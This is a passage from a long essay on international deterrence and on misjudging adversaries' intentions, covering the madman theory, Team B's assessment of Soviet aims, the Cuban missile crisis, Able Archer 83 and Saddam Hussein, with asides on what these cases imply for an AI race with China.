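The larger test used 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders, each recording whether one started a dispute with the other. The average chance of this was 0.7 percent. For a pair at that level, the estimates imply that the chance rises to about 6 percent if the potential target has a strong reputation for madness, and to about 1.1 percent if the reputation is slight. Leaders who seemed mad were therefore worse at deterring others. The finding for strong reputations held when McManus changed the sample,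 the definition of a dispute and the way she measured madness.

It is less certain that the reputation caused the disputes. Governments may call a leader mad because they already expect to fight him. McManus used reputations from the year before and allowed for recent disputes, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it. Saddam Hussein also appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influenced the result.

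The other test measured how often the threatened state resisted by responding in kind, across 759 disputes. On average, 42 percent did. The estimates imply a figure of about 59 percent when the challenger had a strong reputation for madness. But only about 14 of the disputes involved such a challenger, and the effect vanished when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years. A slight reputation for madness seemed to help leaders whose country had less than about 40 percent of the pair's combined military capabilities. McManus suspects that a reputation for madness often backfires because others don't trust the leader's promises of peace.

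In the same data, a threatened state whose leader had a strong reputation for madness had an estimated chance of about 22 percent of responding in kind, roughly half the average. One would not expect this of leaders who ignore consequences. But the result reversed when McManus counted only the top 5 percent of leaders as having such a reputation, so it is only weak evidence that these leaders are cautious.

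Few leaders acquire a reputation for madness. McManus reports in Good Authority's *Perhaps Putin thinks acting crazy is a good strategy* that the press accused fewer than 8 percent of leaders in office from 1986 to 2010 of insanity even once, and fewer than 2 percent regularly. Vladimir Putin was not among them, and acquired the reputation suddenly in 2022, around the time of the invasion of Ukraine. This suggests that the label can reflect observers' surprise at what a leader has done as much as any lasting trait.

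Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, found somewhat more support for the madman theory in five survey experiments. Seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but it also did the leader significant harm at home, which could cancel those advantages. In 2025 Trump paused his tariffs for 90 days after the public and business reacted very negatively, and Responsible Statecraft argues that this weakened his position with other governments. Seeming mad might harm an authoritarian leader less, since fewer people can punish him for it.

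### If a rival really ignored losses

If a rival's leaders were insensitive to loss, economic sanctions, threats of sabotage and treaty penalties would not restrain them. A lead in AI would not restrain them either if it worked only by making the consequences of a confrontation worse, because better weapons raise *L*, which these leaders ignore. Their insensitivity to loss is therefore a weaker argument for racing than it seems.

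A lead could still help through denial, which means making a challenge unlikely to succeed instead of punishing it afterwards. Suppose success is worth 50 to the rival, and it could use the same resources for something else worth 5. Even if it ignores losses, it will choose the alternative once the challenge's chance of success falls below 10 percent. Good cyber defences could therefore restrain some opponents who still care about succeeding but whom no punishment would deter. Low odds of success would not deter a leader who attacked at random, so others could be safe only by taking away the means of attack or blocking every attempt.

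Anyone who argues for racing because China can't be deterred therefore has to show that the American lead would be large enough to block or disarm China. While building that lead, the United States could not rely on fear of retaliation, or on Aschenbrenner's offer of a settlement, to stop such a rival from attacking American data centres.

If the fear is that China will lose control of its own AI, winning the race would not by itself prevent that. A careless government that finishes second can still build a dangerous system a few months later. The leader would have to use its advantage to stop the rival's project or to protect everyone from the result, and it would already have run the risks of racing.

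Total insensitivity to losses is an extreme case. A government that gives losses a tenth of their proper weight is badly irrational, but in the table it still holds back if it thinks punishment is at least as likely as not. To restrain such a government, others would need to be good at detecting violations and willing to respond to them, neither of which necessarily requires being ahead in AI.

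## Expansion or fear: how the United States read Soviet intentions

Advocates of racing more often portray China as expansionist than as irrational. Expansionism is hard to verify, because a frightened state may buy the same weapons as an ambitious one. American analysts argued for decades about whether fear or ambition drove the Soviet Union. Around the end of the Cold War, researchers asked some of the Soviet officials involved what they had been thinking, so this is one of the few cases in which later evidence can test the analysts' claims.

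### The Team B exercise

American intelligence agencies regularly prepared a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces for the president. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, thought the estimates had understated the danger this posed. In August 1975 its chairman proposed a competing analysis of the same secret data. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. Outside experts formed three teams in 1976, and the one that studied Soviet objectives became known as Team B.

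Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members included two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt, and Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation. Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz were among its advisers. In its report, which the CIA has since released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately picked people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held, and that twelve weeks had not been enough time.

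The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) that this choice of members had predetermined the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that it was reasonable to ask people who had disagreed with earlier estimates, because the purpose was to find out why those estimates had been misleading. Sceptics may indeed find errors that a balanced panel would miss. But when organisers choose panel members for their opinion, the members' agreement is little evidence that the opinion is right.

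Team B's main charge was that the estimates suffered from mirror-imaging. Analysts had learned a great deal about Soviet weapons from satellites and listening posts but little about what the weapons were for, and Team B thought the analysts had filled the gap with American assumptions. Because Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and military spending as a drain on living standards, Team B argued, the analysts had assumed Soviet leaders did too. *From the Archives* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025) argues that some of the mistakes Team B identified still distort American assessments of adversaries.

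Team B inferred Soviet aims from military doctrine, Russian history and weapons programmes. It treated what Soviet leaders told their own officials as a guide to policy, and discounted their milder statements to foreigners as attempts to influence opinion abroad. It saw civil defence, hardened command posts and large missiles as parts of one effort to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It concluded that Moscow sought "global Soviet hegemony", and warned that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

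The team gave little weight to fear as a Soviet motive. It argued that Russia had probably invaded others more often than others had invaded Russia, and that Russians thought they could be safe only at their neighbours' expense. It conceded that Soviet leaders had been cautious and had backed out of confrontations with the United States even when this was humiliating. But it attributed their caution to military weakness, and treated arms control talks as a Soviet way to slow the American response. Almost any Soviet restraint was therefore compatible with its theory, as long as the Soviet Union was weaker. Its one testable prediction was that Soviet leaders would take more risks as their position improved.

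### A weapon that nobody had seen

To win a nuclear war, the Soviet Union would have needed to find American missile submarines. According to the latest estimate, it had little chance of detecting and tracking them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B pointed out that the Soviets had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without sound, yet American analysts knew of no working system. The team found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

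Failing to detect a weapon is not, by itself, evidence that it exists. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that analysts put the chance that the Soviets have a weapon at 50 percent, and the chance that they would miss it if it existed at 40 percent. If they then find nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 29 percent. Even if the Soviets could hide the weapon perfectly, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

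Heavy Soviet spending was a fair reason to start with a higher estimate. Team B was also right to object to a confident ten-year forecast about technologies that Americans understood poorly. It asked for a thorough review and insisted only that the Soviet chance of success was not zero. Its reasoning was weaker when it treated the lack of a visible system as a hint that a hidden one existed.

### Pipes on winning a nuclear war

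Pipes presented part of the argument to the public in July 1977 in a Commentary magazine article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". He argued that the Soviets believed a country with better preparations and a better strategy could win such a war and survive as a viable society, and that they did not accept that it would be mutual suicide. The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Defense* (1977) reports that he told a Harvard audience that October that the Soviets would surpass the Americans in almost all aspects of nuclear arms development by 1981 or 1982.

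A government can prepare to win a war without wanting to start one. According to *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, the Soviets also saw preparing to survive and defeat the main enemy as a way to prevent nuclear war. So even if Pipes was right about Soviet doctrine, it did not follow that the Soviet Union was planning to attack.

### What Soviet officials said afterwards

John Hines, a former American army officer, had worked for about nine years among government analysts of the Soviet Union. In 1989 he and his colleagues at BDM, a Pentagon contractor, began interviewing the people those analysts had written about. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains records of interviews with seven Americans and 22 Soviet officers, officials and specialists. The most senior Soviet was Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff.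 General Andrian Danilevich, who had directed the staff's three-volume work on strategy, gave the most testimony. Other Soviet interviewees came from the missile industry and the Communist Party's Central Committee.

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises the officials' accounts. In 1968 a Defence Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. During an exercise in 1972, officers told Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button, and that he wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise. In 1981 the General Staff again concluded that using nuclear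 weapons would be catastrophic.

Soviet ideology still held that the country could survive such a war, but according to the interviews, nobody in the leadership believed it. If so, Pipes described the doctrine correctly but was wrong about what the leaders thought. Team B had argued that Communist rulers could not tell their own people things they did not mean without causing confusion, but on this subject they apparently did so for years.

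Almost all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Part of their evidence was that American missile silos looked poorly protected and stood close together, so they assumed the United States planned to launch the missiles before an attack could destroy them. Team B had drawn an equally alarming conclusion from the opposite evidence, arguing that Soviet efforts to harden command posts showed an intention to fight a nuclear war instead of relying on deterrence. According to the interviews, Soviet political leaders wanted hardened silos and better command systems so that they could retaliate after an attack and would not have to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same reasoning as Team B when they claim that fortifying data centres would reveal belligerent intentions.

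Soviet plans for a war in Europe also looked like plans for conquest. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, described a plan that covered the continent as far as the Atlantic beaches, with a counter-offensive of 500 kilometres in the first five to seven days. The plan assumed that NATO had attacked first. That assumption could have been a pretext, since an aggressor would also call its offensive a counter-attack, so the plan is compatible with either expansion or fear.

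### Who drove the build-up

Fear was one reason Soviet leaders kept building missiles, even if they did not expect to win a nuclear war. The interviewees said that Moscow wanted more intercontinental missiles than the United States because it thought Washington was trying to stay ahead. The Soviets, like the Americans, exaggerated their adversary's capabilities. Sergei Blagovolin, an analyst at a Moscow institute, told Hines that around 1971 he had worked on an estimate that American industry could be producing 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year within months of mobilising. Officials used that estimate to justify Soviet weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s.

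The defence industry was another reason. Factories delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, and when officials proposed cutting missile production, managers objected that workers would lose their jobs. Brezhnev's health had been failing since the early 1970s, which left much of the decision-making to the industry's chiefs. Hines (1995) concluded in his doctoral thesis on the same interviews, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, that the nuclear build-up had been relatively unresponsive to US actions.

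This finding means Team B was right that Soviet programmes were not mainly a reaction to American ones, but a missile built to keep a factory open is poor evidence of a plan for world domination. It also makes it less likely that American restraint would have slowed the Soviet Union down. Anyone who expects China to respond to American restraint on AI needs evidence that Chinese programmes respond more to American actions than the Soviet missile industry did.

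### How far to trust the interviews

The interviewees had lost the Cold War and had reasons to describe their side as defensive. Many disliked tape recorders, so Hines and his colleagues wrote some records from notes or memory. They sometimes had to question interviewees in front of coworkers, but asked again in private when they could. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not convinced that the arms industry had been so powerful.

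The witnesses also contradict each other. Akhromeev said that striking first on warning of an attack had not been technically possible until very recently. Batenin said that if Soviet forces had detected NATO preparing a nuclear launch, they would have wanted to launch a nuclear first strike. If Batenin is right, the threat was real but came from fear. Burr and Savranskaya note that American war plans contained a similar option. Hines and his colleagues thought American officials had underrated this danger and might have done something during a crisis that led the Soviets to fire.

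The testimony is strongest on how Soviet officers and engineers thought about nuclear war, and contains much less about what political leaders hoped to gain in Africa, Asia or Western Europe. Team B itself had written that Moscow preferred to win by other means and keep nuclear weapons in the background. The interviews are therefore strong evidence against the claim that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, but only weak evidence against the claim that they wanted to dominate the world.

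### The missiles in Cuba

In 1962 American analysts made the opposite mistake and expected the Soviet Union to be more cautious than it was. That summer it sharply increased its military deliveries to Cuba. On 4 September the White House warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if it found offensive missiles there. A week later the Soviet news agency Tass replied that the Soviet Union had no need to place nuclear weapons outside its own territory, according to Commentary's *The Missiles of October*.

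In a special estimate issued on 19 September, parts of which Alpha History reproduces, the intelligence agencies judged that the main purpose of the build-up was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The analysts also considered whether Moscow might send missiles that could hit the United States. Heitchue (2022) explains that they had no hard evidence of this, so they tried to consider the choice from the Soviet point of view. They reasoned that Soviet leaders would expect such a move to outrage the American public and government, so they thought it unlikely, though they did not rule it out. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

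Sherman Kent had headed the office that drafted the estimate. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) accepted that the estimate was wrong but defended its reasoning. He argued that the analysts had correctly foreseen that the United States would not tolerate the missiles, and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had misjudged the American response. In his view, no method of analysis could be expected to predict exactly when an opponent would make a dramatic mistake.

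Kent's defence is only partly convincing. The analysts judged the American reaction well, but they needed to know what Khrushchev thought it would be. If he believed the United States would probably accept the missiles once they were in place, sending them could have been a reasonable gamble. The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) traces how he changed his mind about the likely American response in September and early October, when the deployment was already under way. Predicting his decision required knowing his earlier view. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, observes that Kent described many of the mental traps analysts fall into, and concludes that being aware of them is not enough.

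The estimate may even have been right about Khrushchev's motive. A government that wants to protect an ally can choose a very dangerous way of doing it, so a defensive aim does not guarantee caution. For the same reason, China might take risks with AI even if it is mainly afraid.

### RYAN and Able Archer 83

Twenty years later, Americans had trouble believing that the Soviets were afraid of them. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the agency that its "main objective" was not to miss signs that an enemy was preparing a nuclear strike, according to History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*. The effort became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Western governments learned about the Soviets' alarm from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain.

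In November 1983, NATO staffs practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. In the exercise's script, fighting between each side's allies in Yemen, Syria and Iran grew into a war between the superpowers, and Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway fell to Soviet attacks (Miles 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*). During the exercise, Soviet forces raised their alert levels and the Soviet Union suspended air traffic, according to a summary in The Week (*Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*).

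In December 1983, CIA analysts wrote that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon, as documents published by the National Security Archive show. Two intelligence reviews in 1984 reached the same conclusion, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, Russia and America Came to the Brink*.

In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose complaints had led to Team B, concluded that the analysts had not taken Soviet fear seriously enough. After interviewing more than 75 American and British officials, the board found that Soviet leaders had genuinely believed the United States was planning a first strike, and that the exercise might have put relations "on a hair trigger".

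Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that the danger from the Able Archer exercise has been greatly exaggerated. He finds that RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983, and that the Warsaw Pact's own observers watched the exercise calmly. If he is right, the KGB had orders to look for an attack but no working system that could have mistaken the exercise for one.

The Soviet testimony supports each side on a different point. Akhromeev told Hines that Gordievsky's account was false and that nobody had considered war imminent. He added that the General Staff would not have shared its secrets with a KGB officer bound for a Western embassy. Akhromeev's subordinate Batenin remembered long hours and could recall no tenser period since the Cuban crisis. These memories are compatible if Soviet officers worried about an American attack for several years but did not expect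 one that week.

On that reading, the CIA was right that Moscow did not think war was about to start, but too quick to treat Soviet alarm as propaganda. American officials knew they were not planning an attack and found it hard to imagine that anyone in Moscow could seriously expect one. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, American analysts also often overlooked how American policies, including those that resulted from their own warnings, could change the Soviet threat, partly because they tended to see Soviet aims as mainly offensive.

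### What the hawks got right

Team B had good reason to distrust the earlier estimates. Those from 1964 said that the Soviet Union did not aim to match the United States in missiles and bombers that could reach the other's territory. But the number of operational Soviet missile launchers tripled in the two years to 1967, and the 1968 estimate predicted that the Soviets would soon overtake the Americans. The estimates had also assumed that the Soviet Union would feel secure and slow down once it reached parity, but it kept building. Like Team B, the BDM study concluded that Moscow wanted superiority.

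Pipes later told WGBH, a public broadcaster, that President Carter's administration had first rejected Team B's findings. Then a panel appointed by Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reached similar conclusions, and Carter issued a directive that changed American nuclear strategy. So people outside Team B also found the argument about Soviet war-fighting plans persuasive, but such plans remained only weak evidence of Soviet aims.

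Many hawks also believe that American pressure helped win the Cold War. This view has some merit, because the arms race was expensive, the Soviet economy was much smaller, and a weaker rival can exhaust itself trying to keep up. Blagovolin told Hines that in the 1980s he had helped reassess the burden of the arms race. The conclusion was that the Soviet Union had made enemies by building a "monstrous production machine", which had also helped ruin its economy.

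The timing makes it harder to credit President Reagan's military build-up in the 1980s with changing Soviet policy. In *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, Trachtenberg cites evidence that Soviet leaders had capped the growth of military spending before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. In 1980 and 1981 they had also privately given up the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which Moscow claimed the right to use force to keep a country in the socialist camp. Akhromeev thought the Soviet Union could find cheap ways to counter Reagan's planned missile defences. Decades of competition probably helped weaken the Soviet economy, but Reagan's build-up may have added less than its supporters think, and it came when Soviet officers were already afraid of an attack.

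The comparison with AI is also limited because the United States had decades to put pressure on the Soviet economy, whereas advocates of racing expect the decisive period in AI to last only a few years.

### Would a secure Soviet Union have expanded?

Soviet officials say they never felt secure, even when they had more missiles than the United States, so the Soviet case cannot fully test whether Moscow would have kept expanding if it had felt secure. The continued build-up after parity therefore doesn't show whether ambition, fear or the arms industry was driving it.

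Soviet behaviour abroad is better evidence, but it is mixed. The 1979 invasion of Afghanistan fits Team B's expectation that the Soviet Union would take more risks as it grew stronger. But Soviet leaders gave up the Brezhnev Doctrine at about the time Team B thought the threat might peak. A state willing to accept almost any loss in order to expand would hardly have done this.

Batenin's recollections of 1987 are even harder to reconcile with the prediction. By that spring, he said, many on the General Staff thought they finally had everything they needed for a deep offensive in Europe. The strategy depended on the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach targets across the continent. Gorbachev had a copy of Danilevich's three volumes on how to fight such a war, but he never read it. In December he signed a treaty that eliminated the SS-20.

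A defender of Team B could reply that Soviet leaders judged their strength by their economy as well as their army, and by 1987 the economy was failing. That would explain why they retreated when their forces seemed ready. But then an analyst who looked only at Soviet military power that spring would have predicted the wrong policy.

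## How the United States and Saddam Hussein misread each other

In 2002, supporters of an American invasion of Iraq argued that threats would not restrain its president, Saddam Hussein, as they had restrained the Soviet Union. American forces invaded the next year and captured his government's files, tapes of his private meetings and many of his senior officials. This material allows a more direct test than the Soviet interviews did, because the tapes record what Saddam said before he knew the outcome.

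The evidence still has gaps. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched for Iraqi weapons and questioned captured officials. Many officials feared prosecution and blamed people who were dead or had fled. Saddam gave most of his important orders orally, and somebody seems to have burned the government's files on security policy.

### Pollack against Mearsheimer and Walt

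Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, favoured an invasion but accepted that Saddam wanted to survive. In *Why Iraq Can’t Be Deterred*, Pollack (2002) called Saddam "unintentionally suicidal" because he misjudged his chances and surrounded himself with people who told him what he wanted to hear. In 1974 Saddam attacked Iraq's Kurds, expecting Iran not to help them, but Iran sent troops. In 1980 he invaded Iran, expecting its new Islamic government to collapse soon after he attacked. In 1991 he stayed in Kuwait and nearly lost power. Pollack feared that a nuclear-armed Saddam would expect his bombs to keep the Americans away while he conquered or blackmailed his neighbours, and that war would then come anyway, on worse terms.

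In *Can Saddam Be Contained?*, the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt (2002) read the same record differently. They counted only two wars against neighbours in about thirty years, and each time Iraq was in trouble and the target looked weak and isolated. By 1980 Iran was urging Iraqi Kurds and Shiites to revolt and trying to assassinate Iraqi officials. By 1990 Iraq was deep in debt from the war with Iran, and Kuwait was pushing down the price of oil by pumping more than its quota. They argued that Saddam held back when he faced clear threats. They thought the United States could contain even a nuclear-armed Iraq, since Saddam would know that using a bomb meant his own destruction.

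The two sides disagreed about whether Saddam's estimates of the likelihood and severity of punishment followed the facts. Neither claimed that he was indifferent to punishment.

Saddam's war with the Kurds shows how hard this was to settle. In *Deterrence Lessons From Iraq*, Amatzia Baram (2012), a historian of Iraq who has studied the captured records, treats the war's end in 1975 as the clearest case in which a threat worked on Saddam. With only enough artillery shells for one more day of fighting, Saddam gave Iran everything it wanted, including control of part of a disputed border waterway. Iran stopped helping the Kurds, and their resistance collapsed within weeks. Pollack was right that Saddam had misjudged Iran at the start, but once his army ran short of shells, he conceded and made a rather good bargain.

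### Kuwait, 1990

Most American analysts thought Saddam was using his army to pressure Kuwait in a dispute over debts and oil, and did not expect him to invade. The American ambassador, April Glaspie, met him on 25 July 1990, eight days before the invasion. She told him that the United States could never excuse settling disputes by force but took no position on the border between Iraq and Kuwait. Mearsheimer and Walt regard this as an unintended green light and conclude that deterrence did not fail, because the United States never tried it.

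The captured records weaken that reading. According to Baram, Saddam thought some American military response was likely. His troops began fortifying Kuwait's airfields and beaches within hours of arriving, and on 7 August he thanked God for having had time to prepare for a counter-attack. He invaded anyway because he expected to win. He told Glaspie that American society "cannot accept 10,000 dead in one battle". He expected the Americans to rely on air power, and thought he could make them stop by attacking their bases in the Gulf. He was roughly right about the chance of punishment but badly underestimated its size. A sterner warning from Glaspie would mostly have confirmed what he already suspected.

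Mearsheimer and Walt's claim is more plausible if they mean that nobody had put an army in Saddam's way. In October 1994 he again moved Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait. The United States sent 30,000 troops and several hundred warplanes and threatened to destroy the divisions, and he pulled them back. But the same deployment might not have stopped him in 1990, because by 1994 he had lost a war to the Americans and had another way to relieve his economic problems, by selling oil under United Nations supervision.

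American analysts wrongly thought Saddam was bargaining when he was ready to fight. Even if they had understood him better, they might not have predicted what he would do, because he kept the plan from his own defence minister and army chief of staff. Leaders of the ruling Baath Party learned only four hours before the invasion that the army would take all of Kuwait, not the small part they had discussed. When Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, asked why, Saddam replied that it made no difference.

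In 1986 Saddam Hussein learned that Washington had secretly supplied missiles to Iran while he was fighting it, and he concluded that the Americans were out to get him personally. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, finds that this belief encouraged him to attack Kuwait. The Washington Institute quotes Glaspie's later remark that it is very hard to persuade people of anything "if they think you are irredeemably hostile". That belief would also have made him harder to deter, since he expected the United States to harm him whether or not he attacked.

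Saddam's refusal to leave Kuwait is easier to defend than it looks. He thought a retreat would cost him the respect of the elites who kept him in power, and many Western experts also expected his army to fight hard. In late October 1990 the Americans announced that they were sending another 100,000 troops. Aziz told him that a president who had sent so many could not back down, but Saddam put the chance of an attack at no more than "50-50". He had also forbidden his generals to give him pessimistic reports and fired those who did, which made it very hard for him to find out that he was wrong.

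### The weapons Saddam held back in 1991

On 9 January 1991 US Secretary of State James Baker met Aziz in Geneva with a letter from President George H. W. Bush. Bush threatened the "severest consequences" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or carried out terrorist attacks on the United States. Saddam set fire to the oil wells and sent out terrorists, who achieved little. He did not use chemical or biological weapons against the coalition or Israel.

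Mearsheimer and Walt count this as a success for deterrence, and cite Aziz and Iraq's former head of military intelligence, who both said Iraq feared nuclear retaliation. Pollack gives other possible reasons. Saddam may have thought he could win without chemical weapons, and the ground attack then moved too fast for his troops to deploy them. Iraqi engineers also knew that their chemical and biological warheads for Scud missiles were poor, so ordinary explosives may have seemed the better way to hurt Israel.

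A tape made that month supports part of each account. Saddam asks whether the "germ and chemical warheads" are ready. He names Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities" as targets, and wants commanders to be able to attack on someone else's order if they no longer hear his voice. Husayn Kamil, the son-in-law who ran his weapons industry, tells him that the chemical warheads are ready at the air bases. The Washington Institute uses this exchange to argue that technical problems cannot fully explain Saddam's restraint. Kamil had every reason to exaggerate, but the argument still holds, because Saddam acted on what he had been told, and defects he did not know about could not have restrained him.

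Fear of nuclear retaliation is a better explanation, although that fear predated Baker's warning. In the autumn of 1990 Aziz was already telling colleagues that using chemical weapons would give the Americans "an excuse for a nuclear attack". Bush's letter can at most have strengthened a fear the Iraqis already had. Bush also treated the three forbidden acts alike in the letter, but Saddam did not. Baram concludes that Saddam heeded only the threats that did not interfere with his most important plans.

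Saddam judged Israel more shrewdly. Israel had always answered conventional attacks with conventional force, so he fired conventional Scuds at it, hoping its reply would drive the Arab states out of the coalition. Israel badly wanted to retaliate, but his plan failed because Washington held Israel back.

Saddam's restraint had a limit. Pollack describes a secret Scud unit with orders to fire chemical and biological warheads at Israel if the coalition marched on Baghdad. Nobody outside Iraq knew about the orders, so they could not deter anyone, and Pollack takes them as a plan for revenge. Mearsheimer and Walt also expected Saddam to use whatever weapons he had if he was about to lose power, and they saw this as a reason not to invade. George Tenet, the head of the CIA, gave Congress a similar warning in 2002.

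Saddam showed restraint after Bush's threat, but according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he also believed that his own weapons had deterred the Americans from going on to Baghdad in 1991. Each government could therefore conclude that its threats had worked, and Saddam had a new reason to want such weapons.

In March 1991, within days of the ceasefire, Saddam used chemical weapons against people who could not retaliate. Iraqi helicopters dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin on Shiite rebels around Karbala. Officials had considered mustard gas but ruled it out because it lingers and coalition forces still in Iraq might have detected it. Even with almost every province in revolt, the government weighed the risk of being caught when it chose which weapon to use.

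### What Saddam wanted a bomb for

Mearsheimer and Walt wrote that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter the United States from overthrowing him. On this point the records support Pollack. *The Israel Factor and the Iraqi Nuclear Program* (Brands, 2011) describes a private meeting in March 1979 at which Saddam told senior Baathists that Iraq would obtain a nuclear weapon from the Soviet Union. He said Israel would then be unable to use its own bombs, and the Arabs could wage a "patient war" to win back the land they had lost in 1967. Saddam had outlined much the same plan in a lecture at Iraq's military staff college the year before.

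This undermines a reassuring argument about deterrence. Mearsheimer and Walt pointed out that nuclear blackmail fails against a nuclear-armed state because carrying out the threat would be suicide. Saddam was counting on the same logic to restrain Israel. If neither side could use its bombs, a long conventional war would be safe enough to fight. Brands and Palkki (*Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, 2011) accept that he also wanted the bomb to protect Iraq, but conclude that its main attraction was offensive. They think his views give good cause for alarm.

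The plan would still have faced serious obstacles. Arab armies might never have started winning, and if they had, Israel might have used nuclear weapons. In 1989 Saddam's half-brother, fearing that Saddam was about to attack Israel, warned him that the Israelis could "wipe us off the face of the earth". Israel's strength had led Saddam to postpone his goal but not abandon it, and he responded to the warning by committing to rebuild the nuclear programme.

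After 1991 Iran seems to have mattered more. Senior officials told the Iraq Survey Group that Iran was the main reason Saddam wanted weapons of mass destruction, with Israel some way behind. By then he had no effective nuclear programme. The alarmed view was therefore largely right about what Saddam would have liked to do with a bomb but wrong about how close he was to having one. Pollack himself warned in *A Last Chance to Stop Iraq* (2003) that outsiders had a very poor record of predicting the programme's progress.

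### Weapons that no longer existed

By 2002 the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons, and expected Saddam to use whatever he had. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said that Iraq's drive for such weapons "brings about the inevitability that they will be used". Record (2003) objected that the administration was close to inferring Saddam's intentions from his capabilities, yet credited North Korea with fairly benign aims even though its leader was, if anything, less predictable. People who argue for racing make the same inference when they conclude what China would do with superintelligence from what it could do.

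Iraq also lacked the capability. United Nations inspections after the Gulf War were more thorough than Saddam had expected, so in July 1991 he ordered Husayn Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq failed to document the destruction, so it could no longer prove that the weapons were gone. One of Saddam's advisers later compared the damage this did to Iraq with the damage from invading Kuwait.

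Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains why Iraq found it so hard to escape this position. Sanctions would stay if Iraq kept denying everything, but revealing more would show that it had lied before and make them less likely to be lifted. After Kamil fled to Jordan in 1995, Iraq handed over many weapons documents that it claimed to have discovered on his chicken farm. The inspectors concluded that Iraq's highest leaders had organised the deception, and began searching places connected with them. Iraqi leaders learned from this that cooperation brought more scrutiny.

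Saddam's subordinates made the problem worse. When he decided in late 2002 to cooperate, weapons industry staff did not believe it, and his vice president, Taha Yasin Ramadan, had to spend three hours persuading them. Some factory managers went on blocking inspectors because they thought Saddam wanted them to. Security officers hid papers about his family and about prisoners, and weapons industry directors hid evidence of illegal purchases of conventional weapons. Saddam himself once left a palace by the back gate as inspectors arrived. To an outsider, this looked like a government hiding chemical weapons.

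Some of the ambiguity may have been deliberate. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, told the Senate that it was meant mainly to deter Iran, RFE/RL reported. Baram thinks that Iraq's own Shiites mattered more as an audience. The Iraqi Perspectives Project, an American military study of captured records and interviews, reported in 2006 that Saddam had refused to remove all doubt partly because doing so might encourage Israel to attack. But his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, and Braut-Hegghammer's account explains much of Iraq's behaviour without it. *Beware of Dog* supports the view that Saddam was bluffing with his statements to FBI interrogators, but after his defeat he had reason to present confusion as strategy.

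A bluff aimed at Iran was safe only if it did not fool the Americans, and Saddam assumed it didn't. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The CIA misread Saddam*, he was sure the CIA knew he had destroyed his weapons, so he saw the sanctions and threats of war as a charade meant to humiliate him. Steve Coll's *The Achilles Trap* (2024), a history that draws on the tapes, likewise argues that Saddam believed the CIA was all-knowing.

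American confidence misled Iraqis as well. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of military industry, knew of no hidden weapons, but he began to wonder whether Saddam had some because President George W. Bush seemed so certain. Iraq's generals had believed in a secret arsenal until Saddam told them in December 2002 that there was none. Before then, a spy who accurately reported the generals' views would have reinforced the Americans' mistaken belief.

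The United States misread Saddam mainly because it assumed that a ruler with nothing to hide would prove it. Saddam wrongly thought that Washington already knew the truth. His goals still gave some grounds for suspicion. Several of his officials expected him to revive the weapons programmes once sanctions ended, although the Iraq Survey Group found no written plan to do so.

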